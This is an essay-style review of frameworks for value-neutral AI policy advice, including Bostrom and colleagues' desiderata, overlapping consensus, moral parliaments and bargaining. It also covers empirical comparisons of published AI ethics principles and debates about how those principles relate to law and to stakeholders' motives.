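In the simplest case, the function adds a fixed amount. Imagine three ministers who rate the importance of economic equality at 1, 4 and 8 out of 10, and circumstances that give each of them reason to add 1. Their new ratings of 2, 5 and 9 are as far apart as before, but an adviser can tell all three to do somewhat more about inequality. The term "vector field" comes from mathematics, where it describes a space with an arrow at every point, like a weather map that shows the wind. Here each point is a set of values, and the arrow shows how someone who holds them should change her policy. Bostrom and colleagues use the term loosely and don't measure any of the arrows.

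The function can also change what a goal means. If everyone could afford excellent healthcare, gaps in income might matter less than gaps in control over AI. But the function has to stay fairly simple. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it would be "nothing more than a lookup table" if every ideology needed its own adjustment. An adviser would then still have to choose a framework or work through them one by one.

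They find enough common patterns to support twelve goals, which they call desiderata.

| Heading | Desideratum | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually, and useful products soon |
| Efficiency | AI safety | Affordable ways to make AI behave as intended, and caution in developing it |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilisation | Drastic measures, such as intensive global surveillance, if nothing else would prevent a catastrophe |
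| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political order, and institutions that keep up with change |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | A share of the gains for everyone exposed to the risk |
| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | A tiny fraction of resources for a wide range of goals that few people oppose |
| Allocation | Continuity | No needlessly large concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power |
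| Population | Mind crime prevention | As little mistreatment as possible of digital minds that can feel |
| Population | Population policy | Coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers who can handle an unfamiliar and highly technical situation |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness | The power to act quickly worldwide, or else to slow AI development down |
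| Process | Adaptability | Laws and norms that people can revise as circumstances change |

Population policy is one area where people with different values could support the same direction. If a country gave votes to digital minds, a party could copy its digital supporters until they outnumbered the human voters. Bostrom and colleagues list three options: deny some persons an equal vote, limit the creation of new ones, or let political power go to whoever pays for the most copies. Conservatives and socialists might choose different options, but both have a reason to choose before the copying starts.

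### Universal benefit

The argument for universal benefit starts from the premise that superintelligence might kill everyone, including people who had no part in building it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but still bears her share of the risk. Under common ideas of fairness, people who expose others to danger owe them compensation. Nobody could compensate her after an extinction, so the compensation has to come from the gains if all goes well. Everyone alive at the time should therefore receive part of those gains.

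The same reasoning applies to other risks that people impose on strangers, and Bostrom and colleagues propose a general Risk Compensation Principle. They caution that governments may discourage useful experiments by charging innovators for the risks they create without crediting them for the benefits they bring to others.

The argument supports more sharing than today, but it leaves the amount open. If a project had a 1% chance of killing everyone, then at $10 million per death each person's risk would be worth $100,000. For 8 billion people that is $800 trillion, roughly seven times the world's annual economic output. If an analyst instead valued each life at $400,000 of future earnings, the girl's share would be $4,000. Choosing between these figures means choosing a measure of benefit, which the vector field approach was supposed to avoid.

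The argument also has no force for someone who doesn't care about fairness, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Some people who care a great deal about fairness would reject the bargain too. A human rights lawyer might say that no payment entitles a company to impose a 1% chance of death on a child who never agreed to it.

### Epsilon-magnanimity

Epsilon-magnanimity, named after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small positive quantity, is generosity that costs the giver almost nothing. Many goals have diminishing returns. For example, the first billion dollars spent on feeding hungry people does far more good than the last. In a poor world, someone who cares only slightly about such a goal will spend the money on something else. But an extremely rich world could achieve it almost completely with a tiny fraction of its resources, so even slight concern is enough reason to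 pay for it.

Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with an income of $40,000 a year for everyone on Earth:

- For 7.6 billion people, the 2018 population, the income would cost 7.6 billion × $40,000 = $304 trillion a year.
- For that to be 5% of the world economy, the economy would have to produce $304 trillion / 0.05, or about $6 quadrillion.
- In 2017 it produced $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for differences in prices.
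- It would therefore have to grow 50 to 75 times larger, which takes about six doublings.

Output per person has doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so at that pace six doublings would take roughly 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that after human-level AI the economy might double every year, or even every month. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years.

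In such a world, whether a rich state gives 1% or 10% matters much less than whether it gives anything. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that policymakers should try above all to prevent generosity from falling to zero. This applies only to goals that people oppose mainly because of their cost. A basic income might be one, but a worldwide ban on blasphemy would not, because many people would object to it even if it were free.

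Wealth alone may not make people even this generous. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a 5% return, they could give away $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give about $50 billion, or 6% of that income. Owners who gave away 6% of a $6 quadrillion economy could pay for the $40,000 income, with some left over. But they might prefer to fund museums, or develop new desires of their own to spend the money on. Forethought points out that some desires have no natural limit, such as the desire to have more than one's rivals.

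The treatment of animals is a more worrying precedent. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a planner who cares a little about animals and a lot about cheap meat, and who will restrict factory farming once society is rich enough. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and by 2025, according to Forethought, it accounted for the slaughter of more than 70 billion land animals, even though the world had grown much richer. The world may still not be rich enough, or good meat substitutes may remove the conflict, but the record so far suggests that people who want epsilon-magnanimity should try to write it into law instead of waiting for wealth to produce it.

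### How neutral the approach is

Bostrom and colleagues say they want to be "somewhat neutral" between common moral views, ideologies and "private interests amongst influential actors". The abstract of an earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, lists states, AI companies, investors and non-governmental organisations among those for whom the desiderata are relevant. Advice that is neutral between Microsoft and the Chinese government could still favour both over a data labeller in Nairobi, who is not an influential actor. She would gain from universal benefit because she would have a claim on the people making the decisions, but she would not be one of them.

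Bostrom and colleagues say openly that they take political feasibility into account, and they could reply that powerful people will ignore advice that disregards their interests. That is a good reason to address the powerful, but it doesn't make the resulting advice neutral from the labeller's point of view.

Continuity is the desideratum that most clearly favours people who already have wealth or power to lose. It would limit two changes that superintelligence might bring. One is concentration, in which fewer people hold more of the wealth and power. AI could cause it by shifting income from workers to the owners of machines, or by letting a regime use automated surveillance to keep control without public support. The other is permutation, in which people change places, so that wealth before the transition is only weakly related to wealth after it.

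Almost everyone has reason to fear concentration, but permutation would help many poor people. If one person owns $910,000, nine others own $10,000 each, and they all swap fortunes at random, everyone's expected wealth becomes $100,000. Each of the nine gains $90,000 in expectation, and the rich person loses $810,000. Bostrom and colleagues concede in a footnote that, ignoring the social disruption, random swapping would benefit the poor at the expense of "incumbent elites". They answer that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons usually want a smaller gap between rich and poor, rather than a few of the poor trading places with the rich.

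The point about lotteries is fair, but an orderly redistribution would also disturb existing holdings. A campaigner who thinks that colonial exploitation produced today's distribution may see the transition as the best chance to correct it, and so oppose continuity. Bostrom and colleagues allow for her view by recommending continuity only "to the extent that" someone dislikes shifts in holdings, perhaps just because she expects to lose from them, and by objecting only to changes that are "unnecessarily large". These conditions make the recommendation hard to dispute, but it no longer applies to everyone.

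*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) later proposed a model that shows what continuity might look like in practice. Companies would develop artificial general intelligence under government rules, people around the world could buy shares, and there would be less risk of a state seizing the companies. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and says he isn't strongly convinced of it. *Open global investment comparisons and critique*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports his argument that the model is robust because it relies on property rights already tested in practice. If the shares rose fiftyfold, an investor's $10,000 would become $500,000 and a labeller's hard-saved $100 would become $5,000, so both would be better off, but the investor would still have a hundred times as much as the labeller.

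Bostrom and colleagues deliberately exclude some interests. In their example, superintelligence might give each of two rivals a stronger reason to harm the other. An adviser could turn this common pattern into the recommendation "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", but nobody would want everyone to follow it, so it fails what they call a universalizability criterion. The criterion also rules out much of the strategy of national dominance, because it makes no sense to advise every country to stay ahead of all its rivals. This exclusion is defensible in advice to the whole world, but it means the approach favours cooperation from the start. The criterion does not exclude continuity, since many people would be glad if everyone respected existing holdings.

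The directions also depend on forecasts. If the world economy only doubled from its 2017 size, 5% of it would give each person about $1,070 a year instead of $40,000, and the case for a universal income would be little stronger than it is now. The case for conditional stabilisation depends on how likely somebody is to discover a cheap way to destroy humanity. Someone who thinks this is very unlikely will be more afraid of the worldwide surveillance. Bostrom and colleagues state their assumptions plainly and invite unconvinced readers to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise.

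A more serious problem arises when two desiderata conflict, because an adviser then needs to know how much each one matters as well as which direction of change it favors. A year's delay might help AI safety and hinder expeditious progress. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that how much it matters to reach the benefits soon rather than eventually depends on a person's values. So longtermists and people who give most weight to those alive today would still disagree. A similar conflict could arise over who decides. Bostrom and colleagues want institutions that can impose global arrangements quickly, and they speculate that people might one day find it "quaint and perverse" to want a say in politics if their input only made outcomes worse. They offer this as an example of a norm to re-examine, not as a prediction, but a republican in Pettit's sense would object to rule by an unaccountable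 power even if it ruled well.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) is a more recent attempt to give advice without choosing a particular future to aim for. It defines viatopia as a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Rawls described "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that people want whatever their other goals. By analogy, Forethought suggests "societal primary goods", which include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe.

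The group's earlier essay gives a good reason to expect such agreement to end. People who think a good life consists of pleasure and people who think it consists of getting what one wants can agree on curing diseases, because illness interferes with both. Once technology lets them pursue their ideals much further, those who value pleasure might choose undifferentiated bliss, which the others would consider almost worthless. Advice that holds under many value systems is therefore most reliable for the early steps, when people mainly need the same means.

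### Overlapping consensus

Rawls faced a similar problem in *Political Liberalism* (1993). Free people will go on disagreeing about religion and morality, so a state based on one doctrine imposes it on everybody else. Rawls hoped that citizens could still agree on principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own doctrine. He called this an overlapping consensus and distinguished it from a truce, which each side keeps only until it is strong enough to get better terms.

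Countries' reasons for signing would matter for a treaty that forbids AI systems to launch nuclear weapons. If two countries sign only because each fears the other's system, the first to build a reliable one may withdraw. The treaty is more likely to survive that development if both believe a human must answer for any decision to kill on that scale, even if one believes it for religious reasons and the other for secular ones.

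Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), applied Rawls's idea to the values that developers build into AI. He argued that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else, and would dominate them by building it into powerful machines. He considered human rights a promising basis for agreement. Some people support these rights because they think life is sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have helped reduce suffering. Scholars have found justifications for human rights in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

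Principles with wider agreement give less guidance. Gabriel observes that rights against violence have broad support but don't specify which goals an AI system should pursue. Rights to healthcare and education would give developers more guidance, but fewer people support them in practice. Agreement on a word can also hide disagreement about its meaning, as with "fairly" in the Dumfries House Principles.

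People who agree on a principle can still disagree about how to apply it. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely settle concrete cases on their own. It cites studies of AI training data created by having people choose the better of several answers. In a substantial portion of cases, the principles conflicted or gave no reason to prefer one answer over another, so someone had to use judgement.

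Gabriel concluded that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature". He thought such a consensus would need principles that people from many cultures had helped shape, that gave concrete guidance, and that people still endorsed after seeing them in practice. Involving many cultures is hard to reconcile with Rawls's limits on who takes part, because he counted only "reasonable" doctrines, whose followers accept fair terms with people who disagree. He had good reason to, since otherwise one fanatic could veto any principle. But somebody has to decide who is reasonable, and the test assumes that people are free and equal, which some traditional and authoritarian doctrines deny.

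### Incompletely theorised agreements

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that people can often agree on a decision without sharing a general theory, as judges do when they settle cases together. Three judges might all order an employer to rehire a worker, one because the dismissal broke a contract, one because it was cruel and one because an earlier court had done the same. Diplomats also reach agreement this way. The philosopher Jacques Maritain told of a meeting during the preparation of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights at which the participants said they agreed about the rights, provided nobody asked them why.

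Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, recommended such agreements to two groups of AI policy researchers, those who study present harms and those who worry about the long term. They thought the method suited urgent problems on which the theoretical dispute is unlikely to end soon. They proposed cooperation on precautions in publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, defences against AI disinformation, and protection from hidden manipulation. For instance, one group might worry about companies manipulating their customers and the other about a future regime using manipulation to fix its values permanently, but both could support the same transparency law.

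Stix and Maas mainly argue that policymakers listen more to a united community. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a common position and helped bring about the 1972 treaty restricting them. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, Stix and Maas suggest, lost political influence. These examples make the claim plausible, but a few chosen cases can't show how much unity usually helps. The missile treaty also ended in 2002, when the United States withdrew because its government now considered missile defence necessary.

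Stix and Maas name brittleness as one of three weaknesses. Because the parties never examine their disagreement, they don't know when it will reappear. If both groups support a new testing agency with a budget of $10 million, it might spend $5 million on checking welfare software for bias and $5 million on testing whether models can help build weapons. Neither group has to say which matters more. If the budget is then cut to $5 million, they have to choose between the two without having agreed on how to do so.

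The second weakness is that an early deal may end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. Stix and Maas admit that by recommending such deals they assume AI policy is urgent, which others may dispute. The third is vagueness. A promise of "responsible AI development" hides the disagreement without producing a policy, so they advise the parties to agree on something definite, such as a certification scheme with named tests. That is good advice, though the named tests may go out of date quickly.

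They include less about people outside the agreement. Researchers who present a shared position have more influence partly because officials hear fewer alternatives. If warehouse workers care most about software that times their breaks, and neither group of researchers does, an agreement between the two groups will probably leave it out.

### Moral theories as voters

People can also be unsure which moral theory is right, and *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) notes that this uncertainty could remain even if they knew all the facts. One response is to give each theory a credence, or probability of being correct, and score every option under each theory. The decision-maker multiplies each score by the theory's credence, adds up the results for each option and picks the one with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

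In the earlier example of face recognition at a railway station, an official might divide her confidence between utilitarianism and a theory of rights. The scores are invented.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Rights score | Total at 60% utilitarian, 40% rights | Total at 90% utilitarian, 10% rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every passenger | 10 | −20 | −2 | 7 |
| Scan only with a judge's permission | 7 | −2 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
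| No cameras | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 60% confidence in utilitarianism, the official would require a judge's permission, which suits both theories fairly well. At 90%, she would scan everyone. She would also scan everyone at 60% if she divided all the rights scores by ten, because the totals would become 5.2 for scanning everyone and 4.12 for requiring permission. No fact determines how many units of utilitarian welfare equal one violation of privacy, yet the method can't work without an exchange rate. A theory with enormous stakes, such as longtermism, can also dominate the total even at a credence of 1%.

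Bostrom (2009) instead suggested a moral parliament, an idea he developed with Toby Ord. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate and vote. Bostrom called the idea "a kind of metaphor" and admitted that it left much undetermined. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops a version with proportional chances voting, in which an option with 40% of the votes has a 40% chance of winning, so even small parties have something to trade.

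A parliament with 60 utilitarians and 40 defenders of rights might consider two bills, one to use cameras to scan passengers for unpaid fines and one to share hospital records with researchers. Under majority rule, the utilitarians could pass both. If each bill's chance of passing instead equaled its share of the vote, each would have a 60% chance. In that case, if the utilitarians care mostly about the research and the defenders of rights mostly about the cameras, both sides do better by agreeing to share the records and drop the cameras. They can make this trade without agreeing on how much welfare would justify a given loss of privacy.

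*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) discusses having a powerful AI simulate such a parliament to decide how to act. If the utilitarian delegates wanted to replace humanity with happier beings, the Kantian delegates could oppose them. Hendrycks warns that this does not guarantee a good result for people, since the outcome depends on who has seats and how they vote.

The rules of negotiation also matter. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses bargaining theory to make the idea precise. In John Nash's standard version, the result depends on what happens if the talks fail, so whoever defines that fallback influences the deal. Delegates might also make threats. In an example from Forethought, someone indifferent to animals threatens to mistreat them to extract resources from someone who cares. And some parties have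 little to trade. For example, two groups that want the same land for temples to different gods can't both get what they want.

Someone also has to decide how much credence each moral theory gets. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which trains software agents to act on several moral theories at once, takes the credences as given and suggests that they could come from the designer's beliefs or a survey of stakeholders. *Accounting for Context* (2026) argues that credences should change with the situation, so it also matters who describes the situation. In the station example, raising the credence in utilitarianism from 60% to 90% was enough to put every passenger under surveillance.

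Gabriel makes the most basic objection, which is that the parliament helps one person who is unsure what to think, while a government has to deal with many people who are fairly sure and disagree. An official who is 90% confident in utilitarianism may reason flawlessly from her own credences, but a passenger who is 90% confident in rights has no reason to accept the result. If the passenger allocated the seats by her own credences, the parliament would vote against the cameras.

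## What comparisons of AI principles documents have found

Comparing the AI principles that organisations have published is one way to find out how far people with different values agree about AI. Companies, governments, universities and campaign groups have issued at least a few hundred sets of principles since 2016, and several teams of researchers have counted the ideas they share. The counts show wide agreement on a short list of words, but much less on what those words require. The largest count stops in 2022, and all of them describe the period before chatbots such as ChatGPT came into wide use.

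### How the counts work

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents, most of them from after 2016. They labelled the ideas in each one, such as "non-bias" or "redress", and grouped the labels into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in 6.

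Other comparisons used different samples and rules. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, chose 21 documents that he considered internationally influential. He counted an issue only if it received at least a paragraph, except in very short documents. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard sorted the contents of 36 documents into eight themes in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Palladino, in *The AI ethical network and its implementation*, coded 61 documents at three levels: values (goals for society), principles (how AI systems should work), and requirements (the specific conditions for meeting a principle).

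*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) has the largest sample, 200 documents from 37 countries. The team combined two online collections with their own searches, split the reading, and had one member recheck everything. They found at least 17 recurring principles. According to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, most of the documents included privacy, transparency and accountability as principles, while very few included truthfulness, intellectual property or children's rights.

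The table shows how often four principles appeared in the smaller studies. The figures for Fjeld and colleagues come from Corrêa and colleagues' summary.

| Study | Documents | Transparency | Fairness | Privacy | Accountability or responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 81% | 56% | 71% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 100% | 97% | 97% |
| Hagendorff | 21 | 71% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
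| Palladino | 61 | 89% | 64% | 75% | 66% |

Some of the variation comes from how researchers coded the documents. Jobin and colleagues' heading "justice and fairness" covers sixteen labels, including consistency, diversity, redress and distribution, so a software company that promises consistent results and a trade union that demands a share of the profits would each add one to the total. Palladino used finer categories and found preventing bias in 48 of 61 documents, fairness as a general principle in 39, and inclusive sharing of AI's benefits in only 11. Much of the apparent agreement on fairness is therefore agreement that software should not be biased.

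A count also gives every document the same weight. Of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, three came from AI Now, a research institute in New York, and one came from UNI Global Union, a federation of unions with about 20 million members.

### One word in three documents

Three documents in Jobin and colleagues' sample give fairness very different meanings. Google's 2018 principles promised to avoid "unfair bias", especially bias related to characteristics such as race, gender and income. The 2019 guidelines from an expert group appointed by the European Commission also covered bias, but added a just distribution of benefits and costs, and a way for people to contest decisions and obtain redress. The Université de Montréal's 2018 Montréal Declaration uses the word "equity", which Jobin and colleagues counted under the same heading. It calls for AI that reduces social inequality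 and helps end domination based on wealth, power or knowledge.

Suppose a supermarket chain plans its shifts with software that shows no bias by sex or ethnicity. The software cuts everyone's paid hours by a tenth, which saves the chain $5 million a year, and staff cannot challenge their schedules. The chain could plausibly claim to meet Google's standard. It would fail the expert group's standard unless staff could appeal, and even then someone would have to judge whether the savings were justly distributed. An appeals procedure would not satisfy the Montréal Declaration if the software still moved money from low-paid workers to shareholders.

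Transparency covers a similarly wide range of recommendations. Jobin and colleagues found recommendations to disclose source code, the use of data, a system's limitations, its likely effects and investments in AI. In Palladino's sample, the ability to explain a system's decisions appeared in 50 documents and access to its data and code in 8. A bank that explained every refused loan in plain language but kept its code secret would meet the transparency principles in many of these documents, though a researcher who wanted to test the code for bias would learn very little.

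Governments have also disagreed about privacy. Corrêa and colleagues recount two examples from Fjeld and colleagues' study. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards accepted that AI could extract more information about people than they had agreed to share. An Indian government discussion paper called for the public to learn enough about data collection to give meaningful consent.

Principles can conflict even when everyone agrees on their meaning. If a hospital's skin cancer software makes more mistakes on dark skin because it was trained on too few photographs of dark-skinned patients, fairness is a reason to collect more photographs, but privacy is a reason to let those patients refuse. Jobin and colleagues identified this tension in the documents and found it unclear which principle should take priority.

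### What companies, governments and campaigners emphasise

Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, looked for differences instead of common ground. They compared 54 documents from public bodies, 26 from companies and 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs), counting universities as NGOs. Two researchers scored each document on 25 topics, giving 0 for no mention, 1 for a minor mention and 2 for a substantive discussion, and then settled their disagreements.

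Public bodies covered an average of 16.6 topics, NGOs 15.5 and companies 12. Length probably explains some of the difference, because company documents averaged 14 pages, compared with 39 for public bodies and 46 for NGOs. On the topics they did cover, companies went into about as much depth as the others.

Priorities also differed by type of organisation. Companies gave relatively high priority to trust, transparency and bias, and engineers can try to solve the last two with software. Governments paid more attention to economic growth and unemployment, while NGOs said more than companies about accountability, misinformation and misuse. Jobin and colleagues found that data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main advocates of audits, while companies were the main advocates of technical solutions. Companies also tended to describe the benefits of AI for customers, whereas other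 documents named "everyone", "humanity" or, in one case, "all sentient creatures". Organisations that all endorsed doing good therefore had different beneficiaries in mind.

About three quarters of company documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group. About three quarters of public documents came from a more open process, and half came from a highly participatory one. Schiff and colleagues relied on what the documents said, so a company that consulted its users without mentioning it would count as closed. More than half of public documents discussed in detail how a particular law applied to AI, compared with a third of NGO documents and a fifth of company ones.

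These findings are good evidence of what organisations chose to publish but weak evidence of why. A company could publish the same page on bias whether it wants to delay regulation, is responding to complaints from customers, or sincerely believes that unemployment is the government's responsibility. Schiff and colleagues consider several explanations of this kind and suggest interviewing the people who wrote the documents.

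The comparisons also give reason to look for economic motives in both government and company documents, rather than assume that government documents serve the public. Many governments stated openly that their main goals were innovation and growth, often in competition with other countries. They usually proposed retraining as the answer to job losses and gave less attention to larger changes in the welfare state.

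### Where the documents come from

Of the 84 documents Jobin and colleagues reviewed, 20 came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom. African and South American countries contributed only through international organisations. *AI Through Ethical Lenses*, a later review of guidelines for AI in healthcare, found eight that met its criteria. Two came from intergovernmental bodies and the other six from the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

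Some of the imbalance comes from how the documents were searched for. According to the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Jobin and colleagues accepted documents only in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, so a Brazilian guideline available only in Portuguese could not qualify. Corrêa and colleagues included Portuguese and Spanish but could not include documents available only in Chinese or Arabic. Nanowerk reports that South America, Africa and Oceania were still underrepresented in their sample. Such samples cannot establish that people in the missing countries had no views on AI ethics, or that they shared the views in the sample.

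A principle can also win support far beyond the countries that drafted it. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) report in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* that six countries outside the OECD, including Brazil and Peru, endorsed the AI principles it issued in 2019. In June of that year the G20, which includes China and Russia, agreed on its own version. Daly and colleagues ask whether a few large powers will set the standards for everyone else. The G20's decision shows that governments outside the OECD found the text acceptable, but a government can accept a text that leaves out its own priorities.

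### Subjects the documents leave out

Hagendorff's study is best known for listing what AI principles documents omit. The hidden labour and resource use behind AI, such as low-paid data labelling, energy use and the mining of raw materials, appeared in only one of the 21 documents he compared, an AI Now report. Employment appeared in eight and whistleblower protection in two. Only the Montréal Declaration addressed democratic control of AI. No document questioned university AI research's dependence on company funding.

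Hagendorff's result depends partly on his threshold for counting a topic. The Montréal Declaration also asks for acceptable working conditions at every stage, from mining to data processing, but presumably its single sentence was too short to count. Hagendorff is wrong that none of the documents discusses existential threats. His sample includes the Asilomar AI Principles, which call for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", and OpenAI's Charter, which is mainly about artificial general intelligence. Schiff and colleagues found the subject rare but not absent, and it was among their six lowest-scoring topics, along with misinformation, cultural sensitivity and psychological effects.

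Hagendorff suggests that the omissions reflect who wrote the documents. Women made up 37% of the named authors, or 31% excluding AI Now's three reports. He argues that a typically male style of ethics favours problems that experts can calculate, such as privacy and bias, over care and social relationships. He notes that AI Now, an organisation led mainly by women, took a broader view. Three reports from one institute are thin evidence for this claim, and AI Now's staff also differed from corporate authors in their training and employer.

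Perhaps the most consequential omission is the option not to build a system at all. Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark argued in *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer* (2019) that such statements focus ethical scrutiny mainly on design. A city council that follows them might reduce the errors in its facial recognition cameras without discussing whether it should have the cameras. Google's 2018 principles were a partial exception, because they listed weapons and some kinds of surveillance among the applications the company would not pursue. Google removed that list in February 2025.

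Some newer documents, such as the Dumfries House Principles and the Global South networks' joint statement of July 2026, cover some of these subjects. A few examples can't show how common such demands have become, but they are a reason to treat the older lists of omissions as descriptions of earlier documents, not current ones.

### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argues that agreement on principles will achieve little by itself. Reviewers had noticed that the AI principles closely resembled the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Mittelstadt replies that these principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks.

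To illustrate his argument, suppose an insurer asks a programmer to write software that rejects expensive claims, and a hospital manager asks a doctor to discharge expensive patients early. The doctor's profession has a shared aim, the patient's health, and she has a duty to put the patient's interests first. The programmer has no equivalent of a patient, and the insurer's main legal duty is to its shareholders.

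The doctor can also draw on a long professional history. Doctors and lawmakers revised medicine's rules after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Programmers have professional codes, but Mittelstadt finds them short and theoretical. If the doctor is unsure how a principle applies, she can consult an ethics committee and earlier cases, while the programmer has few tested methods for turning "fairness" into code. A doctor who discharges patients recklessly can also lose her licence, whereas programmers generally don't need a licence to work.

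The difficulty of turning principles into practice especially weakens the argument from consensus. An insurer might interpret "fairness" as a rule that its software should wrongly reject claims from men and women at the same rate. It might then require a test every three months and allow a difference of two percentage points. Someone could accept fairness as a principle but reject this rule, or accept the rule but reject the two-point margin. Mittelstadt points out that each step needs its own justification, which agreement on the word "fairness" does not provide.

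Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals also have budgets and that doctors have abused patients despite their codes, but replies that strict regulation stops medical institutions from simply putting profit before patients. His comparison with medicine therefore supports law at least as much as it undermines principles. He accepts that the principles could count as a success if they led to a regulatory framework with clear duties to the people AI affects.

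### From principles to conduct and law

An experiment can show whether principles change anyone's behaviour, which counting words cannot. Hagendorff describes a 2018 experiment by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The participants responded to eleven ethical scenarios at work, about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. Some first saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the others.

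Hagendorff concludes from this and other evidence that ethics guidelines mostly have no effect on decisions. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that showing people a general code does little to change their answers to hypothetical questions. A company that gave a review team the power to stop a product might get a different result. Staff can also influence a company directly. In 2018 Google's employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google decided not to renew it. The company published its AI principles a few days later, so they cannot have caused the decision.

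Defenders of vague principles usually argue that these principles prepare the way for law. Palladino found that the 61 documents had a common vocabulary but no common normative framework. He still argues that such shared ideas give lawmakers legitimate criteria from which to derive detailed rules, and have influenced the first binding requirements. Critics answer that companies use the same documents to persuade lawmakers that no rules are necessary. Both effects are possible, and reading the documents alone cannot establish which was stronger.

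The European Union offers some evidence that principles documents can influence law. The preamble to its AI Act cites the expert group's 2019 guidelines and repeats their seven main requirements. The Act makes one of the seven, human oversight, a legal duty for high-risk systems. The citation shows that legislators had the guidelines in mind, but not that the law would have been different without them.

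Legislators gave some principles more force than others. The Act relies largely on voluntary codes of conduct for environmental wellbeing, another of the seven. It requires developers of high-risk systems to check their training data for bias, which covers the most widely shared meaning of fairness. It contains no general rule on the just distribution of AI's benefits and costs, although the expert group's definition of fairness included that too. If the supermarket chain's scheduling software counted as high-risk, the chain would have to tell its workers about it and assign someone to oversee it, but the Act would not entitle the workers to any of the $5 million.

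## Who writes and lobbies for AI rules, and what that shows about their interests

The text of a principles document is weak evidence of the motives behind it. In *Identifying stakeholder motivations in normative AI governance*, Heymans and Heyman (2024) looked for research methods that could reveal such motives. They reviewed 27 studies of people's interests, strategies and hidden agendas, on subjects as varied as Dutch youth policy and Australia's treatment of asylum seekers. Most of these studies analysed what people had said or written openly, and few investigated what they might be concealing. Heymans and Heyman also concluded that writers on AI often allege hidden motives but seldom test the allegation.

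The most common allegation is ethics washing, which means using ethical language to improve an image or delay regulation without changing conduct. Heymans and Heyman distinguish it from "ethics shopping", in which an organisation picks the principles that suit it, and "ethics bashing", in which someone attacks ethical principles out of self-interest.

Critics who accuse a company of ethics washing can fairly easily check whether its conduct has changed. A bank that publishes a fairness policy in January and is still using the same biased credit model in December hasn't changed its conduct. But its engineers may have tried to fix the model and failed, or the managers who wrote the policy may never have told the engineers about it. A critic who says the policy was a deliberate distraction needs evidence of what those managers knew and wanted.

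### Three ways to question a policy

Suppose a government announces a $50 million programme to retrain 5,000 clerks who lost their jobs to AI, and a large AI company pays half the cost. Analysts could study the programme with any of three methods Heymans and Heyman describe, and would learn something different from each.

Bacchi (2012), in *Introducing the ‘What’s the Problem Represented to be?’ approach*, starts from the idea that people's proposals reveal what they think needs to change. She asks six questions, which an analyst might answer like this:

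1. What does the policy treat as the problem? The clerks lack skills.
2. What does that assume? There are jobs for people with new skills, and employers will automate whatever the government does.
3. How did this view of the problem come about? The ministry may have run similar courses when factories closed.
4. What does it leave unquestioned? It ignores whether employers should have replaced the clerks, and who keeps the savings.
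5. What are its effects? A clerk who still can't find work may blame herself, and voters may not think to ask about the savings.
6. Where do people spread and defend this view, and how could others challenge it? Ministers repeat it in speeches, and a trade union could answer with figures on job vacancies.

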